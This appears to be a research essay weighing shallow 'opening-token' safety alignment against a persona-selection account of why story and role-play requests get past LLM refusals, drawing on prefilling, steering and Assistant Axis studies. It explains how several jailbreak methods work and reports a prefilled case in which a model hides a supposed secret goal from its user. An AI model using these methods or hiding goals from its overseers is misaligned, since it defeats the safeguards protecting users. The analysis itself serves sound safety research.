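For plain requests, it is reasonable to assume that a response that opens with a refusal will stay a refusal. When Qi and colleagues prefilled their two chat models with any of five refusal openings, none of the responses was harmful. The assumption is less safe when the user plans around it. Wei and colleagues describe a jailbreak that asks for a lecture on content policy, then a line that drops the lecture and turns to the request. A story could likewise start with a disclaimer from the Assistant and then fulfill the request.

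All the figures in the following example are invented.

| Request | Chance of a non-refusal opening | Chance of harm after it | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Story, only the opening step changed | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Story, both steps changed | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

The story raises the chance of harm by 0.71. If the opening step changes first, it accounts for 0.39 of that rise, and the continuation step adds the other 0.32, or nearly half.

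The split depends on which step changes first, though. If the continuation step does, the chance of harm rises only from 0.01 to 0.018, because 98 percent of responses still open with a refusal. The change in the opening then adds the remaining 0.702. Neither order is the correct one, so it is safer to report the two factors separately. The story made a non-refusal opening 40 times as likely, and harm after such an opening 1.8 times as likely, which multiply to the full 72-fold increase.

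In this example, the assumption about refusals matters most for the plain request. If 1 percent of responses that open with a refusal turn harmful anyway, the total for the plain request rises by 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098, which nearly doubles it. The total for the story rises by only 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002.

In the strictest version of the opening-token explanation, a story changes only the opening step and not the continuation step. A higher continuation figure for stories would count against that version, but it wouldn't prove that a new character had taken over. For a plain request, the few responses that don't open with a refusal might begin with a safety warning or a question about the user's reasons, and these seldom lead to harm. For a story, they mostly begin with narration. This difference in openings could by itself change the average chance of harm. To separate its effect from a change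 in the continuation step, an experimenter would have to compare responses that start with the same words.

### Imposed openings and chosen openings

The opening-token explanation is weakest at the opening step. In a prefilling experiment, the experimenter imposes the opening, and the model has to continue from it even if it gave those tokens a probability of almost zero. In a story, the model generates the first words itself, because its own probabilities now favour "The harbour" over "I cannot".

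Shallow safety alignment can explain why a response that has started to comply carries on, but not why the story made a refusal unlikely at the first token. If anything, it makes this more puzzling, because safety training changed the model's behavior most at the first few tokens.

The four attacks that Qi and colleagues discuss don't face this problem. Prefilling writes the opening for the model, and fine-tuning changes the weights that produce it. With an adversarial suffix, the model chooses its own first words, but the suffix comes from a search for text that produces the desired ones. Sampling attacks rely on repeated attempts. A story request can work on the first attempt, with no search, no access to the weights and no control over the response, so it must have changed something about how the model reads the request.

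Measurements inside models suggest that the change happens before the response begins. Chat models read a few fixed formatting tokens between the user's message and their own response. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that a model may accept a harmful request at the request's last token yet refuse it at the last formatting token, which suggests that the refusal forms there. Xie and colleagues find that jailbreak prompts make the model's activity match the "refusal direction" much less closely. This direction is a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones and controls whether the model refuses.

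Chowdhury and colleagues measured how role-play changes the difference between a model's internal states for harmful requests and for harmless ones on the same topic. Their score is 1 if the difference is as strong under role-play as it is for plain requests, and near 0 if it has almost disappeared. In the later layers of three models, on one test set, the score was still 0.75 to 0.80 at the request when role-play had overturned a refusal, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the formatting tokens just before the answer. When the model refused despite the role-play, the score at those tokens was 0.26 to 0.30.

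When the team added the missing difference back at those formatting tokens, refusals returned in up to 100 percent of cases with the best settings. That figure is probably too high, since the team chose the settings on the same requests it tested. In related experiments, reversing the effect of the scenario also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, so the edits affect refusal in general, not only refusal of harmful requests. None of the role-play settings was an ordinary story.

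Even so, the result puts the cause of the non-refusal opening before the opening itself, though the first words could still matter a great deal for what comes next. According to the persona explanation, the cause is that the model is now predicting a different character's words. A defender of the opening-token explanation has to identify a different cause.

One possible explanation is a gap in the safety training. A base model learns many abilities from its vast training text, and the much narrower safety training doesn't cover all of them. Wei and colleagues call this "mismatched generalization". Their clearest example is a request written in Base64, a code that represents text as strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 could read and answer such requests, but had probably never seen training examples that refused them. Models may likewise have seen thousands of refusals of plain requests but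 very few refusals of requests for harmful stories. A model would then write the story by default, without any change in its character.

This answer was probably better in 2023 than it is now. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses WildJailbreak, a public training set that includes harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks, with role-play, hypothetical framing or an assigned persona. An 8-billion-parameter model refused these requests 17.5 percent of the time, which would be hard to explain if it had never learned to refuse anything in the form of fiction. A defender can still say that a few standard role-play prompts don't prepare a model for every kind of story.

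A more serious problem with this reply is that shallow alignment doesn't explain the gap in the training data, though the gap may well be real. Suppose a developer used only plain requests to train a model to stop harmful answers at any point. If the training didn't carry over to stories, the model would still write harmful ones. Wei and colleagues treat gaps in the training data as a separate failure from the competition between objectives that they use to explain forced openings. Xie and colleagues blur this distinction when they summarise the same paper as arguing that jailbreaks are essentially about suppressing early refusal.

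The other possible explanation is competition between objectives. Developers reward models for following instructions, and writing a story is usually a harmless instruction, so a story request might put more pressure on the model to comply than a plain request for the same information. Wei and colleagues found that such pressure can change the opening. Rules that forbade apologies and common refusal words led GPT-4 to answer harmful requests, and reversing the rules, for example by telling it to consider apologising, removed the effect. An ordinary story request contains no such rules, but the form it implies leaves little room for an apology.

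This reply explains the opening, at least in outline, without a change of character. It doesn't explain why the model gives more weight to the harmless story than to the harmful part of the request. The opening-token explanation is most convincing as a partial one, because shallow alignment accounts for much of how the model continues after the opening but not for how it chooses the opening.

### When the harmful part comes late

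Suppose the old smuggler's story runs for 400 tokens before anything harmful appears. The boat comes in, the nephew ties it up, and the two eat supper before the smuggler starts to explain the procedure. A reader who saw only the opening couldn't tell whether the story was harmless.

At first sight, the opening-token explanation fits this case very well. The harmful part comes long after the opening, where safety training had most effect, so the model should continue much as its base model would. Yuan and colleagues give two reasons to expect this kind of failure. A model that decides whether to refuse at the start may not have enough information yet, and a model that has learned to refuse only at the start cannot refuse later. They illustrate this with a code-completion attack, in which the harmful request emerges only as the model fills in the code. Models with more conventional safety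 training fail to stop at that point.

How well this applies to the smuggler story depends on what the user asked for. If the user asked only for a tale about a smuggler and his nephew, a story opening was the right response. The failure comes at token 400, when the model writes the procedure and nothing stops it. But if the user asked from the start for a story that includes the procedure, the request already contained all the information needed to refuse. Lack of information then can't explain the missing refusal, and the question about chosen openings remains unanswered.

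In both versions, the first few tokens no longer explain much about whether the story turns out harmful. A harmful story and a harmless one could open with the same sentence about a quiet harbour, so that sentence can't determine which one the model writes. It can only keep a refusal from appearing at the start. Whether harm follows depends on the request, which is still in the model's context at token 400, and on the hundreds of tokens the model generates after the opening.

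Those choices also cast doubt on the idea that an aligned model behaves "much like" its base model. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the story has ten points at which it could turn away from the procedure, and that harm requires it to pass all ten. If the base model turns away 2 percent of the time at each point, it reaches the procedure in 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82 percent of stories. If safety training raises that rate to 10 percent, the aligned model reaches it in only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 percent. Measured next-token probabilities might differ only slightly between the two models at any single point, but the models would behave very differently over the whole story.

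None of those plot turns has to look like a refusal. The nephew might fall asleep, or the smuggler might decide that the boy is too young to know. So a researcher testing the opening-token explanation on harmful content that comes late in a story has to read the story to the end as well as check how it begins.

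## The persona explanation and how it accounts for the same results

Under the persona explanation, a story request changes the model's first words because the model is now speaking as someone else. The opening-token explanation does not easily account for this change.

### Many characters, one Assistant

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues covers both stages of training. Pre-training is the stage that produces the base model, and post-training is everything that comes after it. The formal statement has four parts:

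1. Pre-training teaches a model to write as many different characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and robots from films. It also leaves open what the Assistant is like. The Assistant could be helpful, rude or manipulative.
2. Post-training works like evidence about which of these is right. Each example pairs a request with a response. Versions of the Assistant that would have given that response become more probable, and the others become less so.
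3. The result is still a range of possible Assistants, so chance and the text of the conversation both affect which one appears.
4. To predict what the system will do, ask what the Assistant would do.

Marks and colleagues claim no originality for the idea, which they trace to several earlier writers, and they put it in words. In symbols, if *c* is the character who might be speaking, it comes to

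$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, c).$$

In the purest version of the persona explanation, post-training changes only the probability of each character, not what each character would say. Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

Some of the best evidence from Marks and colleagues comes from cases where training a model on one behavior changes others that seem unrelated. A model trained to use archaic names for birds may go on to claim that the United States has 38 states, as if it were still the nineteenth century. The only obvious connection is that a person who used those names would probably have lived then. Models trained to write insecure code sometimes express a wish to harm people, an effect called emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4o by Wang and colleagues, who found a pattern of internal activity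 that strongly controls this effect. The same pattern is active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. So the model seems to use some of the same internal activity to represent a villain and to behave badly as the Assistant.

### From the model to the story

Most of the persona explanation comes from Marks and colleagues. They describe the Claude character as preferring not to answer harmful queries, and they hold that the conversation affects which character appears. We can infer from their model that a story request makes characters without that preference more likely, and that those characters provide what the Assistant would have withheld.

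This inference is most natural for first-person role-play, where the user names a new speaker and the Assistant doesn't speak. It is less certain for an ordinary story, because the Assistant might still be the one writing. Marks and colleagues make a comparison about training that also helps here. A child praised for bullying learns to bully, but a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act. In the same way, training a model on insecure code doesn't make it broadly malicious if the user in each example explicitly asked for insecure code.

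If that is right, a good-natured Assistant can write a wicked smuggler and still be the Assistant, so its scruples should still govern what it writes. When it writes a harmful story anyway, it has probably mistaken the request for a harmless one rather than changed character. The persona selection model could therefore be true while the persona explanation of fiction is false, at least for stories with a narrator.

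The persona explanation's prediction depends on which persona the model adopts. A model that speaks as the smuggler should teach the nephew properly, because the smuggler wants to, but one that speaks as a thriller writer should skip the chemistry, as thriller writers do.

### The Assistant Axis

If the Assistant is one character among many, researchers should be able to find it among the others inside a model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for it in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They had each model play 275 roles, from reviewer and consultant to ghost and leviathan. For each role, the model answered 240 questions, such as how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work, under each of five instructions, giving 1,200 responses. A separate language model judged how fully each response took on its role, and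 the team dropped responses that didn't take it on.

For the remaining responses, the team recorded the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally for each token, and averaged them over the response. This gave each role a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. They did the same for the model answering as itself, the default Assistant. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average position of the fully played roles to the position of the default Assistant.

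The Assistant direction was close to the main direction along which the roles differ from one another. The default Assistant sat almost at one end of that main direction and in the middle of the others. The three models ordered the roles very similarly along it, with correlations above 0.92. When the team added the Assistant direction to the activations of two base models, the models became more likely to describe themselves in terms of supportive work such as therapy or consulting. This supports the claim that post-training builds on characters the model already had.

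Lu and colleagues then tested 1,100 pairs of a persona prompt and a harmful question, covering 44 kinds of harm. The persona prompts told the model to be someone likely to comply, such as an extremist. The models gave harmful responses in 65.3 to 88.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent when they received the question alone.

That is a large difference, but the prompts change more than the character, so the team also kept the prompts the same and changed the model's activations. Pushing the activations away from the Assistant end slightly raised the rate of harmful responses, and pushing them towards it significantly lowered the rate. In most of the cases where the response became harmless, the model still engaged with the question instead of refusing. For example, when Llama was asked as an "eco-extremist" how to disrupt polluting businesses, it suggested boycotts instead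 of vandalism.

A constant push could damage a model's other abilities, so the team developed a gentler method called activation capping. It acts only when the activations fall below a set level on the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0).$$

Here *h* is the model's activations at one layer, *v* is the direction of the axis (with length one), ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is how far *h* extends along that axis, and τ is the minimum. If τ is 10 and the activations reach only 4, the formula adds 6 along the axis. If they reach 12, it leaves them unchanged.

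In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful responses to the persona prompts by nearly 60 percent without lowering performance on four tests of general ability. Anthropic, in its summary of the study, puts the reduction at roughly 50 percent. The team chose the layers and the minimum based on results from these same kinds of prompts, so the effect on new ones could be smaller. A 60 percent cut would reduce harmful response rates of 65.3 and 88.5 percent to about 26 and 35 percent, which are still far above the rates for plain questions.

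This is evidence about cause, since the prompts stayed the same and only the activations changed. It's less clear exactly what the team changed, because the axis contains everything that differs on average between a model playing a role and the same model answering as itself, including tone and whether it mentions being an AI. The axis probably isn't just a "refuse or comply" switch, because the questions behind it were about personality and the steered models mostly redirected instead of refusing. But the team intervened at every token, including the response's first, so the experiment doesn't show whether a push towards the Assistant works by changing how the response begins or what comes later.

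Distance from the Assistant also only partly predicts harmful answers. In another experiment, the model first played one of the 275 roles while answering an unrelated question, and then received a harmful question. Its position on the axis in the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second at 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for about 15 to 27 percent of the variation. Responses near the Assistant end were very rarely harmful. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Moving away from the Assistant seems to make harmful answers possible, and whether the model gives them depends on the character it adopts.

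The results for ordinary stories are mixed. In the team's simulated long conversations, the models stayed in the Assistant's range when they helped with writing, much as they did with coding, while conversations resembling therapy or about the nature of AI moved them away from it. But requests to write in a particular voice were among the individual messages associated with low positions on the axis. So a model may well remain the Assistant while it drafts a story, but leave that range when the user asks it to take on a particular voice. These everyday conversations don't show what happens when the story includes a dangerous procedure.

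In a long role-play, the model can also drift out of character. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a broker of inside information. Questions about the broker's background moved it further from the Assistant, while requests for explanations moved it back. After enough explanations, it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions. Across the simulated conversations, the user's latest message predicted well where the next response would fall on the axis. Anyone applying the persona explanation therefore has to consider the whole conversation, especially the last message. The three models aren't frontier models, and the team tested them without step-by-step reasoning, so the results could differ in the systems most people use.

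### A persona that refuses more

If a persona can make a model refuse less often, a different persona should be able to make it refuse more often. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, gave a small chat model, Qwen2.5-7B, a "Safety Monitor" persona and tested it on 79 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection of jailbreaks. Refusals rose from 42 prompts (53.2 percent) to 56 (70.9 percent).

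Part of this rise can be explained without any theory of characters, because the full persona description includes an instruction to keep "firm boundaries against genuinely harmful content", which is close to a direct order to refuse. The bare sentence "You are a safety monitor" is a cleaner test, and it raised refusals by 8.9 points, or seven prompts. The average refusal rate across all twelve personas tested, including a mathematician and a literary type, was 53.2 percent, the same as with no persona. So the effect depends on which character the prompt describes, as the persona explanation predicts. I'd still treat a difference of seven prompts as a hint, especially since the model being tested usually also judged its own refusals.

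The result also varies between models. With the Safety Monitor, Llama-3.1-8B went from 19.0 to 29.1 percent on the same prompts, while Mistral-7B stayed at 68.4 percent. Two models trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs refused almost nothing with any persona. Hu and colleagues conclude that this later training had erased the models' safety training, and that a persona can only amplify behaviour a model still has.

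That conclusion is hard for a simple persona view to explain. A model trained on text about safety monitors should be able to predict roughly how one would answer, even if its own Assistant persona no longer tends to refuse. But Hu and colleagues cut every response off after 256 tokens, and models of this kind reason at length before they answer, so some may never have reached the point where a refusal would appear.

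### Prefilling as evidence about the speaker

Marks and colleagues offer a persona explanation of prefilling, even though prefilling mentions no new character and so seems at first to fit the opening-token explanation better. They argue that if a response begins "Sure, I'm happy to help you", the only consistent way to continue is to help. They add that many jailbreaks work by the same principle, that a response which starts out helpful will continue that way.

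In their terms, the opening is evidence about the Assistant. Take two possible versions of it, one that refuses harmful requests and one that complies, and suppose that after a harmful request the model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The refusing version would begin "Sure, here is how" once in 10,000 responses, and the complying version half the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the complying version after that opening is

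$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.0001} \approx 0.98.$$

The figures are invented, but they show how a few tokens can overturn a strong tendency to refuse. The choice of tokens matters, because both versions might begin with "Hello!" equally often, and that opening would then leave the probabilities unchanged. This fits Wei and colleagues' test, in which the greeting failed.

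The speaker here is still the Assistant, but a more compliant one. Marks and colleagues say the same about many-shot jailbreaks, in which the prompt contains a long series of examples where the Assistant answers harmful questions. They describe these examples as overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with everything. Many-shot jailbreaks don't fix the opening of the response, so the same reasoning covers an attack that works entirely through the prompt.

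Another of their examples suggests that a prefilled opening can also change the character the model plays. They began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about being careful not to reveal a secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", reasoned about how to hide this goal, and then gave the user a bland answer that didn't mention it. Making paperclips is a stock goal of rogue AIs in stories and thought experiments, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training would have produced it. The prefilled words implied a character with something to hide, and the model filled in the rest of that character from its pretraining data.

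The persona view can also account for the divergence curve, although this is an inference and not a claim by Marks and colleagues. Suppose a base model gives the complying speaker a probability of 0.7, and the aligned model gives it 0.01. After "Sure, here is how", the same calculation raises the probability to more than 0.999 in the base model and 0.98 in the aligned model. The KL divergence between their probabilities for the speaker falls from 1.14 to about 0.09. If both models write each character the same way, their next-token predictions must also converge. Safety alignment would then be a change of character that looks shallow because it is measured on text that reveals the character.

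The refusal openings that Qi and colleagues gave to base models fit too, because they make a refusing speaker far more probable.

The success of prefilling doesn't show which explanation is right. Both predict that a compliant opening will lead to a compliant answer and that safety training will have less effect later in the answer. They differ on why the opening matters. On the opening-token view, it takes the model past the part of the answer that safety training changed. On the persona view, it indicates which character is speaking, so an opening that doesn't indicate this should matter less.

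### Whether any result could count against it

The persona view is used to explain prefilling, persona prompts, refusals and villains, so it might explain too much. One reader raised this objection in the comments on the forum copy of Marks and colleagues' post. The reader argued that if models trained on insecure code had not become malicious, the persona view could have explained that just as well, because most people who write insecure code are careless rather than wicked. Surprising predictions made in advance would support the view much more than explanations after the fact.

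One of the post's authors replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary carelessness because they contain serious vulnerabilities for no apparent reason, and that what matters is whether training makes malice more common. The author also pointed to the bird names, where a null result would have been hard to present as a success. The reader conceded that this example was harder to explain away but didn't give up the general point. I think the reader is right about the need for predictions and the author is right about the bird names. The view's flexibility depends on how clearly a text points to one kind of speaker.

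For fiction, the persona explanation often doesn't make a clear enough prediction. One can say that the smuggler has taken over if a story gets past a refusal, and that the Assistant is still there and writing responsibly if it doesn't. Prefilling has the same problem. After forty harmful tokens, 43 percent of Llama's continuations stayed harmless. One can say that the Assistant reconsidered in those cases, but the persona view did not predict that figure.

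Marks and colleagues describe an even plainer case. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its private reasoning that it does, but began its answer with "No", then corrected itself and apologised. Their best guess is that the model failed to reconcile two conflicting ideas of the Assistant, one who says "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic and one who knows the answer. They explain prefilling attacks by the model's tendency to stay consistent with its opening, but attribute this case to a failure of consistency. Either explanation could be true, but a view that allows for both needs a way to predict whether a model will follow its opening or abandon it.

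An error counts as evidence against the persona selection model only if the text serves some purpose other than portraying the character. For example, a character in a story might say that water boils at 50 °C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right temperature. Neither case would count as evidence, because the author was still trying to write the character. The error would count if the author had chosen the digits to send readers a coded message.

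Adversarial suffixes are harder to explain by this rule. They are often gibberish, and Marks and colleagues doubt that a model would predict a more compliant Assistant when the user types gibberish. They think these attacks instead exploit faults in the network that disrupt its portrayal of the Assistant, and compare this to getting a story's author drunk. Once the suffix has produced a compliant opening, the model continues it for the same reason it continues a prefilled one.

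This is plausible, but it limits the persona explanation. The fault explains why the response opens without a refusal, and the idea of characters adds nothing to that part. It also means that a model can start complying while still portraying the Assistant, only badly. A successful jailbreak, whether it uses a story or gibberish, is therefore never enough to show that the character changed.

Refusal may not depend entirely on character. Marks and colleagues report that a small share of a chat model's internal features, under 1 percent in one study, appeared after pre-training, and that these often relate to behaviour such as refusal. Chat models also withhold some very dangerous content outside any dialogue with the Assistant. Marks and colleagues mention the possibility that post-training adds something like a content filter to a model that otherwise still simulates characters. A story could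 get past such a filter without changing the Assistant's character. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* calls persona theory an incomplete model of how AI behaves now, and Marks and colleagues leave open how much it explains.

The persona explanation of fiction is easier to test than the general model because it claims that a specific event occurs, in which the model shifts from the Assistant to another character. Researchers can use the Assistant Axis to look for that shift without first checking whether the answer was harmful. The axis is an imperfect measure because a single direction probably misses part of the Assistant's character. But if stories regularly produced harmful answers while the model stayed at the Assistant end of the axis, the Assistant would be the one writing them, which would be strong evidence against the persona explanation.

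## Measurements that can tell the two explanations apart

To find out whether the first words or the character matters, an experimenter has to change one and hold the other fixed. With prefilling, they can make the same harmful request plainly and as fiction, and start both responses with identical words.

### The crossed experiment

Take a set of harmful requests and put each one in three ways: plainly, in a story about someone who would gladly give the information (the old smuggler), and in a story about someone who wouldn't (say, a harbour master who has spent his life catching smugglers). Both stories ask for the same details. Then start the responses in four ways:

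- a free opening, where the model chooses its own first words
- a neutral opening, which doesn't commit the response to anything
- a compliant opening, such as "Sure, here is"
- a refusing opening, such as "I cannot help with that request."

That makes twelve conditions. A judge reads every response to the end and records whether it contains harmful content.

In its strictest version, the opening-token explanation holds that the framing *f* stops mattering once the opening *o* is fixed. For a given underlying request,

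$$P(H \mid f, o) = P(H \mid o).$$

The framing can still affect free responses, because it changes how often each opening occurs:

$$P(H \mid f) = \sum_o P(o \mid f)\,P(H \mid o).$$

The strict version of the first-words explanation also predicts that the harm rate for free responses should equal the average of the harm rates for the fixed openings, weighted by how often free responses begin with each one. Under the persona explanation, the two generally won't be equal, because the framing still affects who is probably speaking after the first words are in place.

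| Opening | Strict opening-token explanation | Persona explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Free | More harm in any story that makes refusal openings rarer | More harm with the smuggler than with the harbour master |
| Neutral | Equal harm in all three framings | More harm with the smuggler than with the harbour master or the plain request |
| Compliant | Equal and high | High, with only a small gap between framings |
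| Refusing | Equal and low | Low, with only a small gap between framings |

The neutral opening is the most informative. Suppose, for example, that the probability that the speaker is a complying one is 1 percent after the plain request and 60 percent after the smuggler story. A neutral opening leaves both probabilities unchanged. But if the experimenter prefills a compliant opening that a complying speaker is 5,000 times as likely to use as a refusing one, Bayes' rule raises them to 98 percent and 99.99 percent, and the gap shrinks from 59 points to 2. An experimenter who tried only compliant openings would find nearly equal harm after both prompts and might wrongly conclude that the opening-token explanation is right.

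Neutral openings are hard to find. "The harbour was quiet" is not a refusal, but it also indicates that a narrator is speaking, so prefilling it after the plain request turns the plain condition into a story. A single word is not much better. Llama-3.1-8B begins most of its refusals with "I", so "The" is a sign of compliance after a plain request, but after a story request it is just an ordinary way to start a story.

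Refusal openings have a similar problem because "I cannot" could also begin a first-person story ("I cannot forget the summer my uncle taught me to sail"). The experimenter therefore needs a full sentence of refusal.

One way to avoid this problem is to use several openings that all avoid refusal but suggest different speakers. The prefills that Struppek and colleagues tested would be a good starting point. They include short, general agreements, openings that adopt an expert's identity, and openings that assign several authoritative roles in a row. These should work about equally well if only the absence of a refusal matters, but the expert openings should work better than simple agreement if the speaker matters. The openings would have to match in length and in how closely they refer to the request, since either could affect the result.

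### Parts of the experiment that researchers have run

No study of the whole design has come to light, but several studies cover parts of it.

Chowdhury and colleagues did the most work on framing. They divided each of their role-play prompts into a persona (who should answer, and in what role), a scenario around the request, and a suffix with the task, rules and output instructions. They tested all eight combinations on four models. Adding the suffix to the scenario raised the rate of harmful answers by 53.7 percentage points, while adding the persona to the other two parts raised it by only 12.4 points.

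This doesn't settle which explanation is right. The model always chose its own opening, so the effect of the first words can't be separated from the effect of everything else in the suffix. The result seems to favour the opening-token explanation, because the suffix sets the form of the output and so probably affects the first words much more than the description of the character does. But the persona came last, when many responses were already harmful and there was less room for an increase. A scenario also implies a speaker, since a simulated attack needs someone to carry it out.

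*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) includes an experiment closer to the refusing condition. Its main model is Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has a different architecture from the transformers in most of these studies. Bosco and Srinivasan computed the model's refusal direction as the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones, and added this direction to the activations throughout the response. They tested this under three attacks, with 200 harmful requests for each. Prefix injection tries to make the model open its response eagerly, while the other two attacks use fiction or a persona.

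| Attack | Harmful responses, no intervention (%) | With the refusal direction added (%) | Share of the attack that survived (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix injection | 98.0 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Fictional framing | 87.0 | 16.5 | 19 |
| Persona role-play | 81.5 | 30.0 | 37 |

If all three attacks worked only by preventing a refusal, the same push towards refusal should stop them about equally well. But persona role-play went from the weakest attack to the strongest once the push was applied. Pushing on every prompt gave the same three rates, so the detector that normally triggers the push doesn't explain the difference.

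This is moderate evidence that role-play does something besides changing how the response begins. It would be stronger if the push had stopped after the opening, so that the rest of the response showed what role-play does by itself. The role-play attack was also a DAN-type prompt, which usually contains many instructions as well as a character.

In Qi and colleagues' tests on plain requests, opening with a refusal always kept the two chat models' responses safe. But when Bosco and Srinivasan suppressed the refusal direction in RWKV-6, another non-transformer, the model often opened with an apology and then offered the help anyway.

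A check for refusal phrases in the first 200 characters counted 28.3 percent of these responses as successful attacks, while a judge that read the whole response counted 54.7 percent. So at least 26.4 percent of the responses had a refusal phrase near the start and were still harmful. The requests were plain and the researchers had deliberately weakened refusal, so this result alone is weak evidence about stories. But Bosco and Srinivasan also report disclaimers followed by compliance in persona attacks on Falcon-Mamba.

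The earlier formula for the two steps assumed that responses stay safe if they open with a refusal. That assumption can fail under role-play, so a researcher also has to measure harm in responses that open with a refusal.

Lyu and colleagues' "random insertion attack" inserts a short harmful passage into a refusal and lets the model continue. Even after a long refusal, the passage can make the rest of the response harmful. Both explanations can account for this. On the opening-token view, later tokens have little protection. On the persona view, the inserted passage is new evidence about the speaker, and it outweighs the evidence from the refusal. The attack does show that a crossed experiment can't assume a response will stay safe because it opens with a refusal, since a story might produce a harmful passage by itself as it continues.

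### Signals before the first token

Researchers can also measure a refusal signal inside the model at the end of the prompt, before the response begins. If fiction has already changed the signal by then, the response's first words can't have caused that change, though they may still carry it into the rest of the response. These measurements are therefore better evidence about how the response starts than about how it continues.

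Fiction could change at least three things by this point. The model might no longer represent the request as harmful. It might still represent the harm, but without that leading to a refusal. Or it might represent a different speaker, which would be the most direct evidence for the persona explanation.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* distinguishes harm from refusal by comparing the model's internal state *h* with two averages, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it accepted:

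$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}}).$$

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. A positive score means the model's state is closer to its state for refused harmful requests. The informative cases are harmful requests that the model accepted. Their scores were mostly positive at the last token of the request but negative at the last formatting token before the response. The model's state therefore resembled its state for other harmful requests as it finished reading the request, but resembled its state for accepted requests just before it answered.

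The formatting tokens also affect refusal directly. Leaving them out lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 96.0 to 58.9 percent for Llama-3-8B, from 100 to 85.3 percent for Llama-2-7B, and from 98.0 to 81.3 percent for Qwen2-7B.

To check that the score at the request reflects harm, the researchers appended a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. When they pushed the model's activations along the harmfulness direction, its answers for harmless requests changed from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The two directions therefore do different things, although pushing along either can make a model refuse.

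The same study applied the harmfulness score to successful jailbreaks. When the harmful request was inside a ready-made jailbreak template, the prompt still scored as harmful in every case for the two Llama models and in 53.5 percent of cases for Qwen2. When the attacker had rewritten the request persuasively, the figures were 41.6 percent for Llama-2, 65.0 percent for Llama-3 and 75.0 percent for Qwen2. So some jailbreaks mainly suppress refusal, while others often also lead the model to class the request as harmless. The study does not report role-play separately, and an ordinary story could resemble either kind.

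If a well-meaning Assistant writes a harmful story because it has mistaken the request for a harmless one, the harm signal should drop at the request itself. In the role-play prompts that Chowdhury and colleagues studied, the signal mostly remains at the request and weakens only at the formatting tokens. The pattern also holds for Gemma, whose plain and role-play prompts didn't differ in their system message. With role-play, the difference between harmful and harmless requests kept about 95 percent of its size at the request but only about 25 percent at the formatting tokens.

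Chowdhury and colleagues also traced which part of the prompt causes this. They left the prompt unchanged and shifted the activations at the formatting tokens towards their average without the scenario. With no persona in the prompt, harmful answers fell by 54.5 points in Llama, 71.7 in Gemma, 36.5 in Qwen2.5 and 13.2 in Qwen3. When they instead shifted the activations towards their average without the persona, harmful answers fell by only 16.1 points in Gemma and 3.7 in Llama, and hardly changed in the two Qwen models. The shifts were two to four times the size of the average difference, so they did more than undo the prompt's effect.

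These results are hard to reconcile with a simple persona explanation, in which naming a new speaker gets the model past its refusal. A broader version, in which the whole scenario determines who is speaking, fits them better. To test that version, it would help to know which information in the scenario the model uses.

In Llama, much of the scenario's effect passes through three attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. Replacing these heads' outputs with those from a run without the scenario cut harmful answers by 56.2 points. The team then tested whether the heads distinguish carrying out an activity from analysing it, which is close to the difference between playing a smuggler and discussing one. Moving the heads' outputs from "carry it out" prompts into "analyse it" prompts lowered harmful answers by 43.8 to 59.4 points, though under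 a simple persona explanation it should have raised them. Swapping outputs between two wordings of the "analyse it" instruction also changed the results, so the heads may respond to wording as much as to the kind of activity.

The most direct test of a persona signal is in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026). They extracted one direction for a compliant persona and another for refusal in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Pushing Llama towards the compliant persona cut its refusal rate from 97 to 2 percent. Adding the refusal direction back in late layers partly restored refusal, but adding it in early layers didn't. (Late layers are the later stages in computing each token, not later parts of the response.) Removing the persona direction in the late layers brought refusal back to its normal rate, but removing a random direction didn't. Zhong and Li conclude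 that the model still computes a refusal but the persona blocks its expression.

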